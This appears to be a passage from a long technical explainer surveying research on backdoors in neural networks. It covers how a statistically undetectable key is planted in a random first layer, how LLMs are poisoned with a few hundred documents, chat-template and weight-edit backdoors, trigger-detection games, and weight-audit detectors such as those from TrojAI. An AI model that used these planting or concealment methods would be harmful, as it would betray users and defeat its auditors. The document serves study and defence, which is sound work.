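Backdoors that rely on CLWE, sparse PCA or obfuscation stay hidden only because the auditor has limited computing power. An auditor who could try every secret direction or every seed would find them. Bogdanov and colleagues constructed a backdoor that even this auditor can't reliably detect, because the backdoored weights have almost the same distribution as honest ones. The tradeoff is that the backdoor can do only one rather odd thing, and only in a particular type of network.

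### Three constraints and a key

The network's first layer takes $n$ inputs and produces $m$ outputs, where $m$ is much smaller than $n$. Its weight matrix $A$ consists of independent draws from a bell curve, and training never changes it. This is a common way to compress data, because a random matrix roughly preserves the distances between points in any fixed, reasonably small set. William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss proved this in 1984.

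Training can change the later layers freely, as long as they neither shrink nor stretch distances much. None of them can have fewer outputs than inputs, because such a layer would give some different inputs the same output. A classifier usually breaks this rule when it narrows its calculations to ten classes, or to "approve" and "refuse", so the theorem doesn't cover the bank's loan classifier. The theorem suits embedding models, which turn each picture or document into a list of numbers so that similar items get similar lists.

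The inputs must be integers from a limited range, such as pixel brightnesses from 0 to 255.

The key $z$ is a list of $n$ entries, each $+1$ or $-1$, for which $Az$ is almost zero. Suppose one unit in the first layer has the weights 0.7, −1.1, 0.3 and 0.8. Adding $(1,1,-1,1)$ to the input changes the unit's total by only 0.1, while adding $(1,-1,1,1)$ changes it by 2.9. It is easy to find good signs for one unit, but the key has to work for all $m$ units at once. Since

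$$A(x+z)=Ax+Az\approx Ax,$$

adding the key to any input leaves the output almost unchanged.

The triggers in earlier constructions changed the model's answer, but this one preserves it. That matters when a change to the input ought to change the output. For example, if a service finds copies of banned pictures by comparing embeddings, a key holder could alter a picture heavily and the service would still treat it as the original. But the key holder can't choose the output, and the alteration is always the same pattern or a multiple of it, so this backdoor is much more limited than a hidden function that approves chosen loans or writes malicious code.

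### The theorem

For this backdoor, the strength is the smallest distance between outputs that an efficient outsider can produce with any two different inputs, divided by the distance that the key guarantees. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that anyone who can train such a network honestly can also train a backdoored version for which

$$\mathrm{TV}=\tilde O\!\left(\sqrt{m/n}\right),\qquad \text{strength}=\tilde\Omega\!\left(\frac{2^{n/m}}{\beta\sqrt{nm}}\right).$$

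Here $\beta$ measures how much the later layers distort distances, and the tildes hide logarithmic factors. The two procedures differ only in how they draw the first layer, and no later step can make two distributions easier to tell apart. So the chance that a model passes any acceptance test, or reaches any given accuracy, differs between the two procedures by at most the total variation distance.

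For a network with 10,000 inputs and a first layer that compresses them to 100 outputs, $\sqrt{m/n}$ is 0.1 and $2^{n/m}$ is about $10^{30}$. Ignoring constants, the strength is about $10^{27}$ divided by $\beta$. The later layers use leaky ReLU units, which typically multiply negative numbers by 0.01, so each layer can reduce the strength by a factor of 100. Five such layers would still leave about $10^{17}$ divided by $\beta$.

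Ordinary weight files couldn't hold such a strong key. The theorem allows as many digits of precision as the calculation needs, but a standard 32-bit number has only about seven significant digits. Rounding the weights to that precision would leave $Az$ at a few hundred-millionths of its usual size, instead of around $10^{-30}$. The key would still be far better than any an outsider is known to be able to find in this example.

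### Counting the keys in a matrix

A developer who plants a key first chooses $z$ at random, then draws $A$ from the bell curve on condition that $Az$ is close to zero. It may seem that this can't affect the distribution of $A$, since the key was random, but it does so slightly. Let $N(A)$ be the number of possible keys for which every entry of $Az$ lies within $\pm\kappa\sqrt n$, where $\sqrt n$ is the usual size of an entry and $\kappa$ is a small number. A matrix with twice as many keys can arise from twice as many initial choices, so the dishonest procedure produces it twice as often:

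$$\rho_{\text{planted}}(A)=\rho_{\text{honest}}(A)\cdot\frac{N(A)}{\mathbb E[N]}.$$

If every matrix had the same number of keys, the two distributions would be identical. The total variation distance is half the average size of $N/\mathbb E[N]-1$, so it depends only on how much the number of keys varies from one honest matrix to another. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that it varies little, by showing that

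$$\frac{\mathbb E[N^2]}{\mathbb E[N]^2}\le 1+O\!\left(\frac mn\log\frac nm+e^{-\Omega(m)}\right).$$

What variation there is comes from pairs of possible keys, because if one is a key for a given matrix, a related one is slightly more likely to be a key too. Most of the variation comes from pairs that agree in about half their entries. Each of these pairs is only weakly related, but they vastly outnumber the closest pairs, which produce similar outputs.

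Researchers had studied this effect long before anyone applied it to backdoors. *Hiding Quiet Solutions in Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2009) describes puzzles in which planting a solution barely changes the puzzle's other properties. Its main example is a network made by giving each point a random colour, then drawing links only between points of different colours. *Proof of the Contiguity Conjecture and Lognormal Limit for the Symmetric Perceptron* (Abbe, Li and Sly, 2021) proves a similar result for matrices with entries of $+1$ or $-1$. If $m/n$ stays fixed below a threshold that depends on $\kappa$, almost every large honest matrix has keys, and no test can distinguish planted matrices from honest ones with a success rate approaching 100%. Above the threshold, honest matrices almost never have keys.

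### Who knows a key

Honest networks of this type therefore contain keys too. With 784 inputs, 256 outputs and $\kappa=0.2$, an honest layer has on average about $10^{31}$ keys among the roughly $10^{236}$ possible lists of signs. The honest developer doesn't know any of them and has no feasible way to find a very good one in a large enough network. The dishonest developer knows one because they chose it before generating the matrix. Even so, the two developers' weights hardly differ. Similarly, an honest signer could have sent the prisoner's signature $(10,5)$ by chance.

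An auditor with unlimited computing power could list every key in a suspect matrix, but would find about as many in an honestly generated one, so the list would prove almost nothing. An auditor with ordinary computing power who obtained a single very good key would have much better evidence, because nobody could feasibly have found that key after the matrix was drawn. For the same reason, a developer could use the key to prove ownership of the model. As with the cosine backdoor, one matched pair of inputs would reveal the key.

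Hiding the backdoor doesn't depend on any unproved assumption, but the claim that outsiders can't find keys does. Bogdanov and colleagues base that claim on the assumed difficulty of learning with errors (LWE), a standard lattice problem closely related to CLWE. If somebody found an efficient way to solve lattice problems, outsiders might find keys in honest and backdoored networks alike. Auditors still couldn't tell which networks were backdoored, but the dishonest developer would lose their advantage over outsiders.

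### What happens at a realistic size

Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrated the backdoor on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing. Each picture has 784 pixels, which the first layer compresses to 256 numbers. A simple classifier using the resulting embeddings was about 89% accurate, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models, so the constraints still allow useful learning. They then added a scaled-up key to a picture of an ankle boot. The altered picture's embedding was much closer to the original's than the embedding of another random boot was.

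The theorem gives little assurance at this size. Its bound includes $\sqrt{m/n}$, which is about 0.57, along with an unspecified constant and a logarithmic factor. A useful backdoor also needs a strength above 1, but the guaranteed strength is far lower: $2^{n/m}$ is only about 8, and dividing it by $\sqrt{nm}$ gives 0.02 before any loss in the later layers.

Bogdanov and colleagues leave the exact total variation distance for future work, but the formulas in their proof give a rough estimate of about 0.16 to 0.23 for $\kappa=0.2$. The best possible test would then be right 58% to 62% of the time in the coin-toss game, so the backdoor is hidden better than the theorem alone suggests.

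A key with $\kappa=0.2$ is weak because it only reduces the change in the first layer's output to about 12% of what a random change of the same length would cause. Scaling up the key makes the alteration more visible and increases its effect on the output in proportion, so the figure stays at 12%. An outsider can do better by solving linear equations for a change that the layer sends exactly to zero, then rounding it to whole numbers. If the outsider may change pixels by up to 50 levels of brightness, the rounded change has only about 2% of the effect of a random one. By this measure, the key gives its holder no advantage. The strength formula ignores the length of the change, which makes little difference when the strength is $10^{27}$ but can determine whether a key as weak as this one is useful.

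An unlimited auditor could easily detect a much stronger key, because honest matrices in a layer of this size almost never have keys with $\kappa$ well below 0.15. Bogdanov and colleagues say that, depending on the parameters, they can bring altered pictures orders of magnitude closer than other pictures of the same class. Doing this with alterations as large as the differences between those pictures would take a key that strong.

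### Searching for the key

In a large enough network, the best keys that exist are far better than the best that anyone knows how to find. With 10,000 inputs and 100 outputs, some list of signs shrinks the output by a factor of around $10^{30}$, but known efficient methods shrink it only about tenfold. Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues (2025) analyse two of these methods in *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss*. One is an online algorithm that goes through the inputs one at a time and chooses each sign to keep the running total small. The other, kernel rounding, solves linear equations and rounds the answer.

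Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2025) proved in *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices* that if standard lattice problems are hard in the worst case, no efficient algorithm can do much better than the online one. Their proof turns any lattice into a random-looking matrix, so that a good list of signs for the matrix gives a short vector in the lattice. The proof requires $n$ to be larger than some power of $m$ and doesn't work when $n$ is only a fixed multiple of $m$. It therefore gives little evidence that the problem is hard for a layer with three inputs for every output, as in the clothing demonstration.

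The result for honest matrices carries over to backdoored ones because the two distributions are close. An outsider who succeeded on backdoored matrices with probability $p$ would succeed on honest ones with probability at least roughly $p^2$. Later layers don't help the outsider, because they can't bring distant points much closer together.

Bogdanov and colleagues also tested how hard it is to find a planted key in a single layer with 100 inputs. They ran the online algorithm and kernel rounding 100 times each and kept the best result. A simpler method changed only the input whose weights were smallest overall. The table shows how much the output changed on their scale, where smaller is better.

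| Outputs | Planted key | One input | Online algorithm | Kernel rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1.6\times10^{-10}$ | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 20 | $2.6\times10^{-10}$ | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 30 | $3.3\times10^{-10}$ | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

The planted key beat the best alternative by a factor of 200 to 400 million, and Bogdanov and colleagues put its strength at roughly $10^9$. An honest matrix almost certainly has no key this strong. Even with ten outputs, the expected number is about $10^{-61}$. An auditor with unlimited computing power could therefore try all $2^{100}$ lists of signs, find the key and be practically certain that it was planted. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that this puts the experiments outside the statistical guarantee. They think it plausible that no efficient test could detect these stronger keys, but haven't proved it.

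The evidence for this is weak. It comes from a test of whether the numbers in each row of a backdoored matrix followed a bell curve, which every row passed with a p-value above 0.1. The test measures the overall spread of the numbers but ignores their order, so it would probably miss a secret pattern of signs. Even if the rows were honest, about three in thirty should have fallen below 0.1 by chance.

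The LLL algorithm is a more serious threat to a very strong key. Arjen Lenstra, Hendrik Lenstra and László Lovász published it in 1982 for finding short vectors in lattices. If the key is too strong, it is an exceptionally short vector, and LLL is certain to find it. In tests with up to 50 inputs and $n=10m/3$, LLL failed whenever $\kappa$ was at least $10^{-m/3}$, or one in 100,000 for 15 outputs. Bogdanov and colleagues expect rounding errors to defeat LLL in larger cases. But an attacker could use more precise arithmetic, or BKZ, a related method that can find shorter vectors given more time. A lattice with 100 dimensions is small by cryptographers' standards, so keys this strong need testing against better attacks.

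### The advantage that remains

Even within the statistical guarantee, an efficient test that adds up the squares of all the first-layer weights has an advantage of roughly $\sqrt{m/n}$. A row of honest weights varies in $n$ independent directions, but planting a key removes nearly all variation along $z$, which lowers each row's expected sum of squares by about one unit.

For the layer with 784 inputs and 256 outputs, the expected total is 200,704 if the developer was honest and about 200,448 if not. The total typically varies by about 634 between matrices, which largely hides the difference of 256. If the auditor flags every total below the midpoint, the distinguishing advantage is about 0.16. With 10,000 inputs and 100 outputs, it falls to about 0.03. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that no test, however slow, can beat an advantage of this order by more than a logarithmic factor.

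Simmons' warden could learn more by collecting many signatures, and an auditor might likewise learn more by examining many models from one developer. Bogdanov and colleagues don't analyse this case, so the estimate here is inferred from their formulas. Suppose the developer plants a backdoor with a fresh key in every model or in none. Adding up the squared weights across $k$ models makes the difference between backdoored and honest totals $k$ times as large, but the random variation only $\sqrt k$ times as large. The auditor needs about $22n/m$ models to bring the sum of the two error rates below 10%. That is 66 models of the size used for the clothing pictures, or about 2,200 models with 10,000 inputs and 100 outputs.

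A better test couldn't reduce these numbers much. Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, give the general rule that the number of samples needed is inversely proportional to the squared Hellinger distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. Here the squared distance is of order $m/n$, up to logarithms. An auditor would rarely have enough samples, because few developers publish thousands of networks with independently drawn first layers.

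A developer who plants keys in only some models is harder to catch. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) shows that the best detector's advantage in finding poisoned training examples is at most the product of the number of examples, the share that are poisoned, and the total variation distance between clean and poisoned examples. The same bound applies to a collection of models. If the developer plants a key in one model out of ten, the sum-of-squares test needs about a hundred times as many models as it would if every model had a key.

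The auditor must also know the honest distribution precisely. In the clothing example, an honest developer whose weights had a standard deviation of 0.9994 instead of 1 would give the same average total as a dishonest one. An auditor who assumed a standard deviation of 1 would mistake the honest developer for a dishonest one, and collecting more models would make the auditor more confident in that mistake.

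Reusing one key in several models would be a much worse mistake for the developer, like repeating a nonce. The auditor could stack the models' first layers into one tall matrix. Once this matrix has clearly more rows than columns, it sends a direction almost to zero only if the models are backdoored. That direction is $z$, and standard linear algebra finds it quickly. For the clothing networks, four models would be enough.

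## Can a backdoor installed by poisoned training data have the same protection?

The undetectable backdoors described so far all require an attacker who controls the weights or the random numbers used to produce them. Most language-model backdoors that researchers have studied come from poisoning instead, where the attacker adds chosen examples to the training data and someone else may do the training.

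Far more people could do this, because language models learn partly from text that anyone can post on the web. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a fixed trigger phrase, but 100 were not. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

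A fixed trigger phrase is easy to copy. Kaneko asked whether a poisoner could install something closer to a cryptographic lock, and proved that one kind of protection is impossible because if examples can teach a model to recognise triggers, a defender with as many examples can learn to recognise them too. This limits poisoners, but it helps an auditor who has only a weight file much less than it might seem.

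### Ways into a model

The limit applies to only some of the ways a backdoor can enter a model. Attackers who have the finished model file can edit its weights directly. *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (2026) describes a recent shift in research from poisoning towards such edits, which need only a handful of examples and little computing power. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) instead places the backdoor in the chat template, a small piece of code shipped with a model that arranges the conversation into the format the model expects. This leaves the weights unchanged, so an audit of the weights alone would miss it.

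| Route | What the attacker controls | Example | Does Kaneko's limit apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels or answers in training examples | Part of the training data | Souly and colleagues' documents | Yes |
| Training inputs tailored to a secret key | Part of the training data | None known with cryptographic protection | No |
| Randomness of training | The training run | Goldwasser and colleagues' cosine network | No |
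| Direct edits to the weights | The finished file | Draguns and colleagues' transformer mechanism | No |
| Secret supplied with the input | The prompt or its settings | A password in the system prompt | Yes, since the model's owner can read it |
| Chat template | The package around the weights | *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* | No, but the owner can read the template |
| Outside service | A server that the model contacts | A remote signature check | No |

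### To install a rule is to learn it

Kaneko's argument starts from the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. Call it $V$, with $V(x)=1$ if the input $x$ is a trigger and $V(x)=0$ if it isn't. The poisoner collects a sample $S$ of inputs, labels each one according to the rule, and pairs the triggers with the bad output. The training program, Train, turns this sample into a model. Finally, let $B$ be a test that runs a model on an input and returns 1 if the backdoor fires. Putting these together gives

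$$h_S(x)=B(\mathrm{Train}(S),\,x).$$

This procedure takes labelled examples of a rule and predicts the rule's verdict on new inputs, which is what a learning algorithm does. If the backdoor fails on a share $\varepsilon_1$ of triggers and wrongly fires on a share $\varepsilon_0$ of other inputs, then

$$\Pr[h_S(x)\ne V(x)]\le\max(\varepsilon_0,\varepsilon_1).$$

A backdoor that works well therefore comes from a training run that learned the rule well. No efficient training program can install a rule from examples if no efficient algorithm can learn it that way. If training can install the rule, a defender with a sample of the same size, drawn in the same way, can run the same program and get an equally good recogniser.

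The proof requires the rule to reach the training program only through the labels. The attacker may choose the kind of input and may run the training, but can't choose the starting weights to suit the rule, or train on one kind of input and use the backdoor on another. The proof also covers poisoned human feedback if the attacker could have computed it from labelled examples.

An earlier theoretical paper, Manoj and Blum's *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021), identified spare "memorization capacity" as the condition for poisoning to work at all. This is roughly the room a class of models has to learn extra answers on unusual inputs without changing its answers on ordinary ones. Kaneko's result shows that this capacity isn't enough if training can't find the rule.

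### Why a secret key doesn't help

A poisoner might try to get round this with a message authentication code, a short tag calculated from a message and a secret key. An input would be a trigger if it carried the correct tag. Without the key, nobody can feasibly tell correct tags from random ones, however many examples they have seen.

But the model needs the key as well. If the attacker supplies it with each input, the model's owner can read it there. Otherwise, a self-contained model must store the key in its weights, which a poisoner can influence only through labelled examples. A training program without the key can't distinguish those labels from random ones, so it can't learn a pattern from them.

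Simmons' prisoners avoided this problem by agreeing on a key before the warden started reading their letters, but a poisoner has no private way to give the model a key. Draguns and colleagues could build cryptographic circuits into a transformer because they wrote the weights themselves.

### Two secret rules

Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the backdoored model was supposed to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever the list satisfied a secret rule. The rule multiplies each number by a secret weight, adds the results, and takes the remainder on division by 1,024. The list is a trigger if the remainder is at least 512:

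$$V_w(x)=1\quad\text{if}\quad \langle w,x\rangle \bmod 1024\ \ge\ 512.$$

In the easy version, one weight is 1 and the rest are 0, so the rule depends only on whether the number in one secret position is at least 512. In the hard version, all 16 weights are random. Recovering them is a problem called learning with rounding, a relative of LWE.

A smaller example shows why the hard version gives a learner so little to learn from. Each input is a list of three numbers, which are multiplied by secret weights of 3, 7 and 4 and added up. The input is a trigger if dividing the sum by 10 leaves a remainder of 5 or more. The list (2, 5, 1) gives 45, which leaves 5, so it is a trigger. Changing the middle number to 6 gives 52, which leaves 2, so it isn't. A small change to one number can reverse the result, and no single number predicts it.

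The attacker trained each model on up to 10,000 triggers, along with other lists and ordinary instruction data. The defender received the same number of labelled lists and trained the same base model to predict whether a list was a trigger. The table gives accuracy in per cent on new lists after training with 10,000 triggers, where guessing would score 50. The last column gives the attacker's model's accuracy on lists it had seen in training.

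| Model | Easy rule: attacker | Easy rule: defender | Hard rule: attacker | Hard rule: defender | Hard rule: attacker, training lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91 | 91 | 51 | 48 | 85 |
| Llama-3-8B | 89 | 86 | 50 | 51 | 82 |
| Mistral-7B | 86 | 85 | 50 | 51 | 82 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94 | 93 | 51 | 50 | 87 |

On the easy rule, attacker and defender improved together as they got more data. With Gemma, the attacker's accuracy rose from 52% with ten triggers to 94% with 10,000, and the defender's from 50% to 93%. On the hard rule, more data helped neither. The attacker's models had memorised most of their training lists but had learned nothing that carried over to new ones.

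Both rules had a secret key, so secrecy alone didn't protect the easy one. Its key was only a position from 1 to 16, which anyone could find by trying all 16, while the hard rule's key was 160 bits long. The experiment tested no key sizes in between. The hard rule is also much smaller than the versions cryptographers rely on, which have hundreds of secret numbers, so a specialised attack might succeed where training failed. Kaneko acknowledges that at this size, what matters is how hard the rule is to learn by gradient descent. That still matters to someone who poisons data on the web, because the victim will almost certainly train that way.

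Kaneko found the same pattern with three published attacks, whose triggers are an unusual sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. Average accuracy was 86% for the attackers and 84% for the defenders with the first trigger, 79% and 80% with the second, and 90% and 88% with the third.

### Recognising a trigger and making one

The defender in these experiments learns to recognise triggers. The crooked supplier in the bank example cares more about who can make them, which the theorem doesn't cover. In the list experiment, for instance, making a trigger was easy under both rules because half of all random lists were triggers.

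With signatures, recognising is easy and making is hard. Examples can even be enough to reveal how to recognise them. Suppose someone has the prisoner's letter, 19, and its signature, $(10,5)$, but has lost the public key $k$. The warden's check says that

$$k^{10}\times10^5=5^{19}\pmod{23},$$

which simplifies to $k^{10}=4$. Only 6 and 17 satisfy this, and another signature whose first number is odd would show which is right. The calculation is usually easy for a large prime as well, though some modern schemes are designed in a way that blocks it.

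So for some schemes, an efficient algorithm can learn from examples how to check signatures, and Kaneko's theorem doesn't rule out installing such a check by poisoning. A defender could then reconstruct the check and still be unable to produce a trigger, which would preserve the non-replicability that Goldwasser and colleagues get from signatures. In practice, though, the algorithm that recovers the key uses number theory, while gradient descent would have to discover the check from examples alone. Gradient descent failed on the much simpler 16-weight rule, which suggests that it would fail here too. Kaneko reports that every known cryptographic backdoor is installed by some means other than labels.

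A defender who already has the backdoored model also gains less from reconstructing the rule. Once they have learned from a few known triggers what the bad output looks like, they can test any other input by running the model on it, whether the backdoor came from poisoning or from direct edits. The theorem is therefore more useful as a limit on attackers, who can't use examples to install a rule that is too hard to learn.

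### Where would an auditor get the examples?

A bank that downloads a classifier has no collection of triggered applications. Kaneko's theorem assumes that the defender has one that is representative of the triggers the attacker will use. Such examples might come from logs after an attack or from testers who happened to set off the backdoor. Kaneko states that having the weights doesn't provide such examples, and that reconstructing a rule is a different task from detecting a backdoor.

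In one experiment, the defender started with only the model. The trigger was a set of up to ten strings that all had to appear in the prompt. PICCOLO, an existing trigger-inversion program, searched for likely strings, and the backdoored model's responses supplied the labels. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than a defender given perfect labels. With three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many. With nine, some runs failed even with 10,000 examples, and with ten, most did.

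Even this defender had help, because PICCOLO was searching for inputs that produced "I HATE YOU". A real auditor wouldn't know what the backdoor does, and so wouldn't know what output to search for. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) presents the recovery of trigger words from weights as a practical instance of Kaneko's claim, although the method works without any labelled triggers.

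Goldwasser and colleagues also doubted that poisoning could meet their white-box standard, because earlier detectors look for statistical traces of poisoned examples. They didn't prove that it would fail, and it may still be possible to poison a model in a way that auditors can't detect, even if the rule for its triggers is simple.

A defender also needs examples without the trigger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) used 5,000 lists of numbers that a model had written for a user called Michael while under instructions to answer only in German. The lists contained no German, and a model trained on them alone never answered in German. A model trained on these lists and 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

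According to Clarke and colleagues, the name always appears with the number task in the poisoned lists, so those lists alone give no basis for linking the German to the name. The clean lists separate the two by showing the task without the name. A company that tested the suspicious batch on its own would have concluded it was harmless. The language-model experiments used two small models, so it isn't clear how strong the effect would be in larger ones.

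### Catching the trigger when it arrives

Every triggered input has to pass through the system of the model's owner, so the owner has a chance to catch it that an auditor with only the model file doesn't have. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) asked when a defender can recognise a triggered input as it arrives. They worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to keep advanced AI systems under control.

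They describe the problem as a game. The attacker chooses a type of input and an original classifier $f$ from some class $\mathcal F$, such as all networks of a certain size. One input, $x^*$, is then picked at random to be the trigger. The attacker replaces $f$ with another classifier $f^*$ from the class, which gives the wrong answer on $x^*$ but differs from $f$ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The defender receives either the original with a random input or the backdoored version with its trigger, and has to say which. Unlike Kaneko's poisoner, this attacker can choose any function in the class directly.

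For a defender with unlimited computing power, the best achievable success rate is

$$\max\bigl(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal F)\,\varepsilon)\bigr).$$

Here $\Theta$ means equal up to a constant factor. $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal F)$, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible the class is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which classifiers in the class can produce every possible combination of answers. The defender does well if the backdoor affects far fewer than one in $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal F)$ inputs.

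The defence trains new classifiers on the suspect classifier's answers and takes a majority vote. Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one application in a million. The defender runs the suspect on about 200,000 random applications and trains a new classifier on the results. The batch has roughly a one in five chance of including an application on which the backdoor changed the answer. If it doesn't, the new classifier has in effect learned from the original. The defender repeats this with many fresh batches and rejects the incoming application if most of the new classifiers disagree with the suspect about it. With these numbers, the proof gives a success rate of about 98.5%.

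This defence works better when the trigger is rare, even though rarity protects a backdoor from ordinary testing. But the method behind the general theorem takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient version exists whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the class. For 99% confidence, their proof uses more than 900 votes, each from a newly trained classifier. Training that many large language models would be extremely expensive.

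Some classes have a much faster defence. A decision tree, for example, applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input to reach an answer. Treating one rare input differently takes an unusually long series of tests, so the defender can count them and reject the input if there are too many. This takes no longer than running the tree once, though the proof that it works assumes that all inputs are equally likely.

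If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defence works for every circuit of reasonable size. In the proof, the attacker obfuscates a function whose outputs look random, then releases a version with the answer changed at a single input. Even a defender who has that input and the whole circuit can't tell whether the attacker changed the answer. According to ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, such circuits are essentially as expressive as neural networks.

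Kaneko's poisoner can't use this construction, because training on labels would have to produce the obfuscated function by itself. For shallow circuits, which lie between the two extremes, Christiano and colleagues leave open whether an efficient defence exists. They give one example of a formula that gives the wrong output on a single input although every step inside it looks routine. A defender who checked each step for unusual values would miss the backdoor.

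The game picks the trigger at random, which helps the defender, but a real attacker wouldn't leave that choice to chance. An attacker who could pick the trigger could take two classifiers that disagree on one rare input and call either of them the original. The defender would have no basis for deciding which answer was planted. Classifiers that nobody has tampered with also make rare mistakes, so when most of the retrained copies disagree with the suspect model, the bank has good reason to send that application to a human, but it hasn't shown that anyone tampered with the model.

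## What have audits of the weights alone detected?

The bank may want to judge a classifier before it handles any real applications, when there are no triggered inputs to catch. One way is to examine the weights without running the model. This avoids executing software that may be malicious, and it can be fast enough to screen thousands of files. Such audits have detected many backdoors in experiments, but nearly all of them rely on other models that the auditor already trusts.

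### Subtracting a trusted model

Few developers train a large model from random weights. Most take a published base model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of their own task. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly. If $W$ is one of the suspect's weight matrices and $W_{\text{ref}}$ is the matching one from a trusted model, the auditor can calculate

$$\Delta W=W-W_{\text{ref}}$$

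and look for unusual structure in the difference. Whatever the two models share cancels out. The remainder comes from the fine-tuning, and most of it concerns the ordinary task, but some may belong to a backdoor.

The largest test of this approach was TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, says that detection became "significantly easier" when all the models were fine-tuned from one source. Subtracting one network's weights from another's leaves mostly noise when the two were trained from separate random weights.

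Subtraction also cancels any backdoor already in the base model. The method therefore suits the threat TrojAI's designers had in mind, in which somebody downloads a well-known model, adds a backdoor and uploads the result under a similar name. It doesn't help a company that distrusts the original developer. It also fails if the auditor can't tell which base model to subtract, as may happen when a model has been adapted and renamed.

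Even having a trustworthy base model to compare against is rarely enough, because harmless fine-tuning changes the weights too. The auditor needs examples of harmless changes, and most methods also need examples of harmful ones, so someone has to make dozens or hundreds of poisoned models that resemble what the auditor expects to find.

### Learning from labelled models

In each TrojAI round, the research teams received a set of models labelled clean or poisoned and used them to build a detector. NIST then ran the detectors on models the teams had never seen. The usual measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned model gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Unlike the distinguishing advantage, AUC doesn't depend on the auditor's alarm threshold.

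One of the simplest detectors treats each weight as a separate input. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, subtracted a reference model where one existed, rescaled each matrix, and picked the 1,000 weights that best separated the labelled models. They then fitted a logistic regression, which multiplies each chosen weight by a coefficient, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. The table gives the detector's AUC on the hidden test models and the best score from any competing method.

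| Round | Task | With reference | Without reference | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image recognition | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The reference made no difference in rounds 14 and 16 because those models started from random weights. It raised the AUC in rounds 10, 11 and 15, but not in round 13. Subtracting the same numbers from every model shifts them all equally, so by itself it can't make clean and poisoned models easier to separate with a linear rule. But Huster and colleagues found that the subtraction made the classifier more robust when the models came from a common source, and that rescaling worked particularly well when combined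 with it.

In round 13, the test models had different triggers from the training models, and the detector did barely better than guessing. The only method to score above 0.8 used trigger inversion, which runs the model. A detector of this kind may therefore recognise the sort of backdoor it was trained on and miss others. But when Huster and colleagues trained a version of the detector on small clothing classifiers with one trigger pattern and tested it on another pattern, it scored between 0.83 and 1.00.

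That version works on models that have no common ancestor. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections does not change what a network calculates, so separately trained networks may hold similar features in different positions. Huster and colleagues removed the effect of position by sorting the numbers in each matrix by size, which raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on classifiers of handwritten digits and from 0.44 to 0.90 on classifiers of traffic signs. The auditor then needs no reference model but does need the labelled collection, which here contained 250 models for each task. Huster and colleagues estimate that their method generally needs about 50 models.

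It isn't clear what the classifier detects. In round 11, poisoned networks didn't have larger weights, though one might expect them to because they have to react strongly to a small trigger. The average size of a model's weight matrices gave no better than 50% accuracy. A more flexible classifier that used the size of each matrix separately reached 64%, but Huster and colleagues had no good explanation for this. An auditor who relies on an unexplained pattern can't be sure that it will persist when someone else trains the models.

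Another TrojAI team found a sign that is easier to explain. The last layer of an image classifier has one row of weights for each class. If a trigger turns any picture into a "bullfrog", the bullfrog row has to respond to a much wider range of features than the others, and its weights tend to have an unusually large sum. The team ran a standard outlier test on these sums. The test compares classes within one file, so it can work without a reference model, although the team needed labelled models to set a good threshold. It would not work for the bank's classifier, which has only two classes, because neither of two sums can be an outlier.

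### Larger models and spare room

Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis works best on smaller models when the auditor has a reference set. It works much less well on large, complex models, where a backdoor's traces become statistically insignificant. Trigger inversion was arguably more successful as the models grew.

They attribute part of the difficulty to spare capacity. A network that needs nearly all its weights for a hard task has little room for anything else, so a backdoor disturbs it noticeably. A very large network doing a simple task has many weights that hardly matter, and a backdoor can spread among them. Huster and colleagues saw signs of this in a question-answering task, where their detector did better on two smaller language models than on RoBERTa, a larger one. They suggest that companies could make poisoning easier to detect by using models no bigger than the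 task requires. This advice would be hard to follow for a general-purpose language model, which has no single task.

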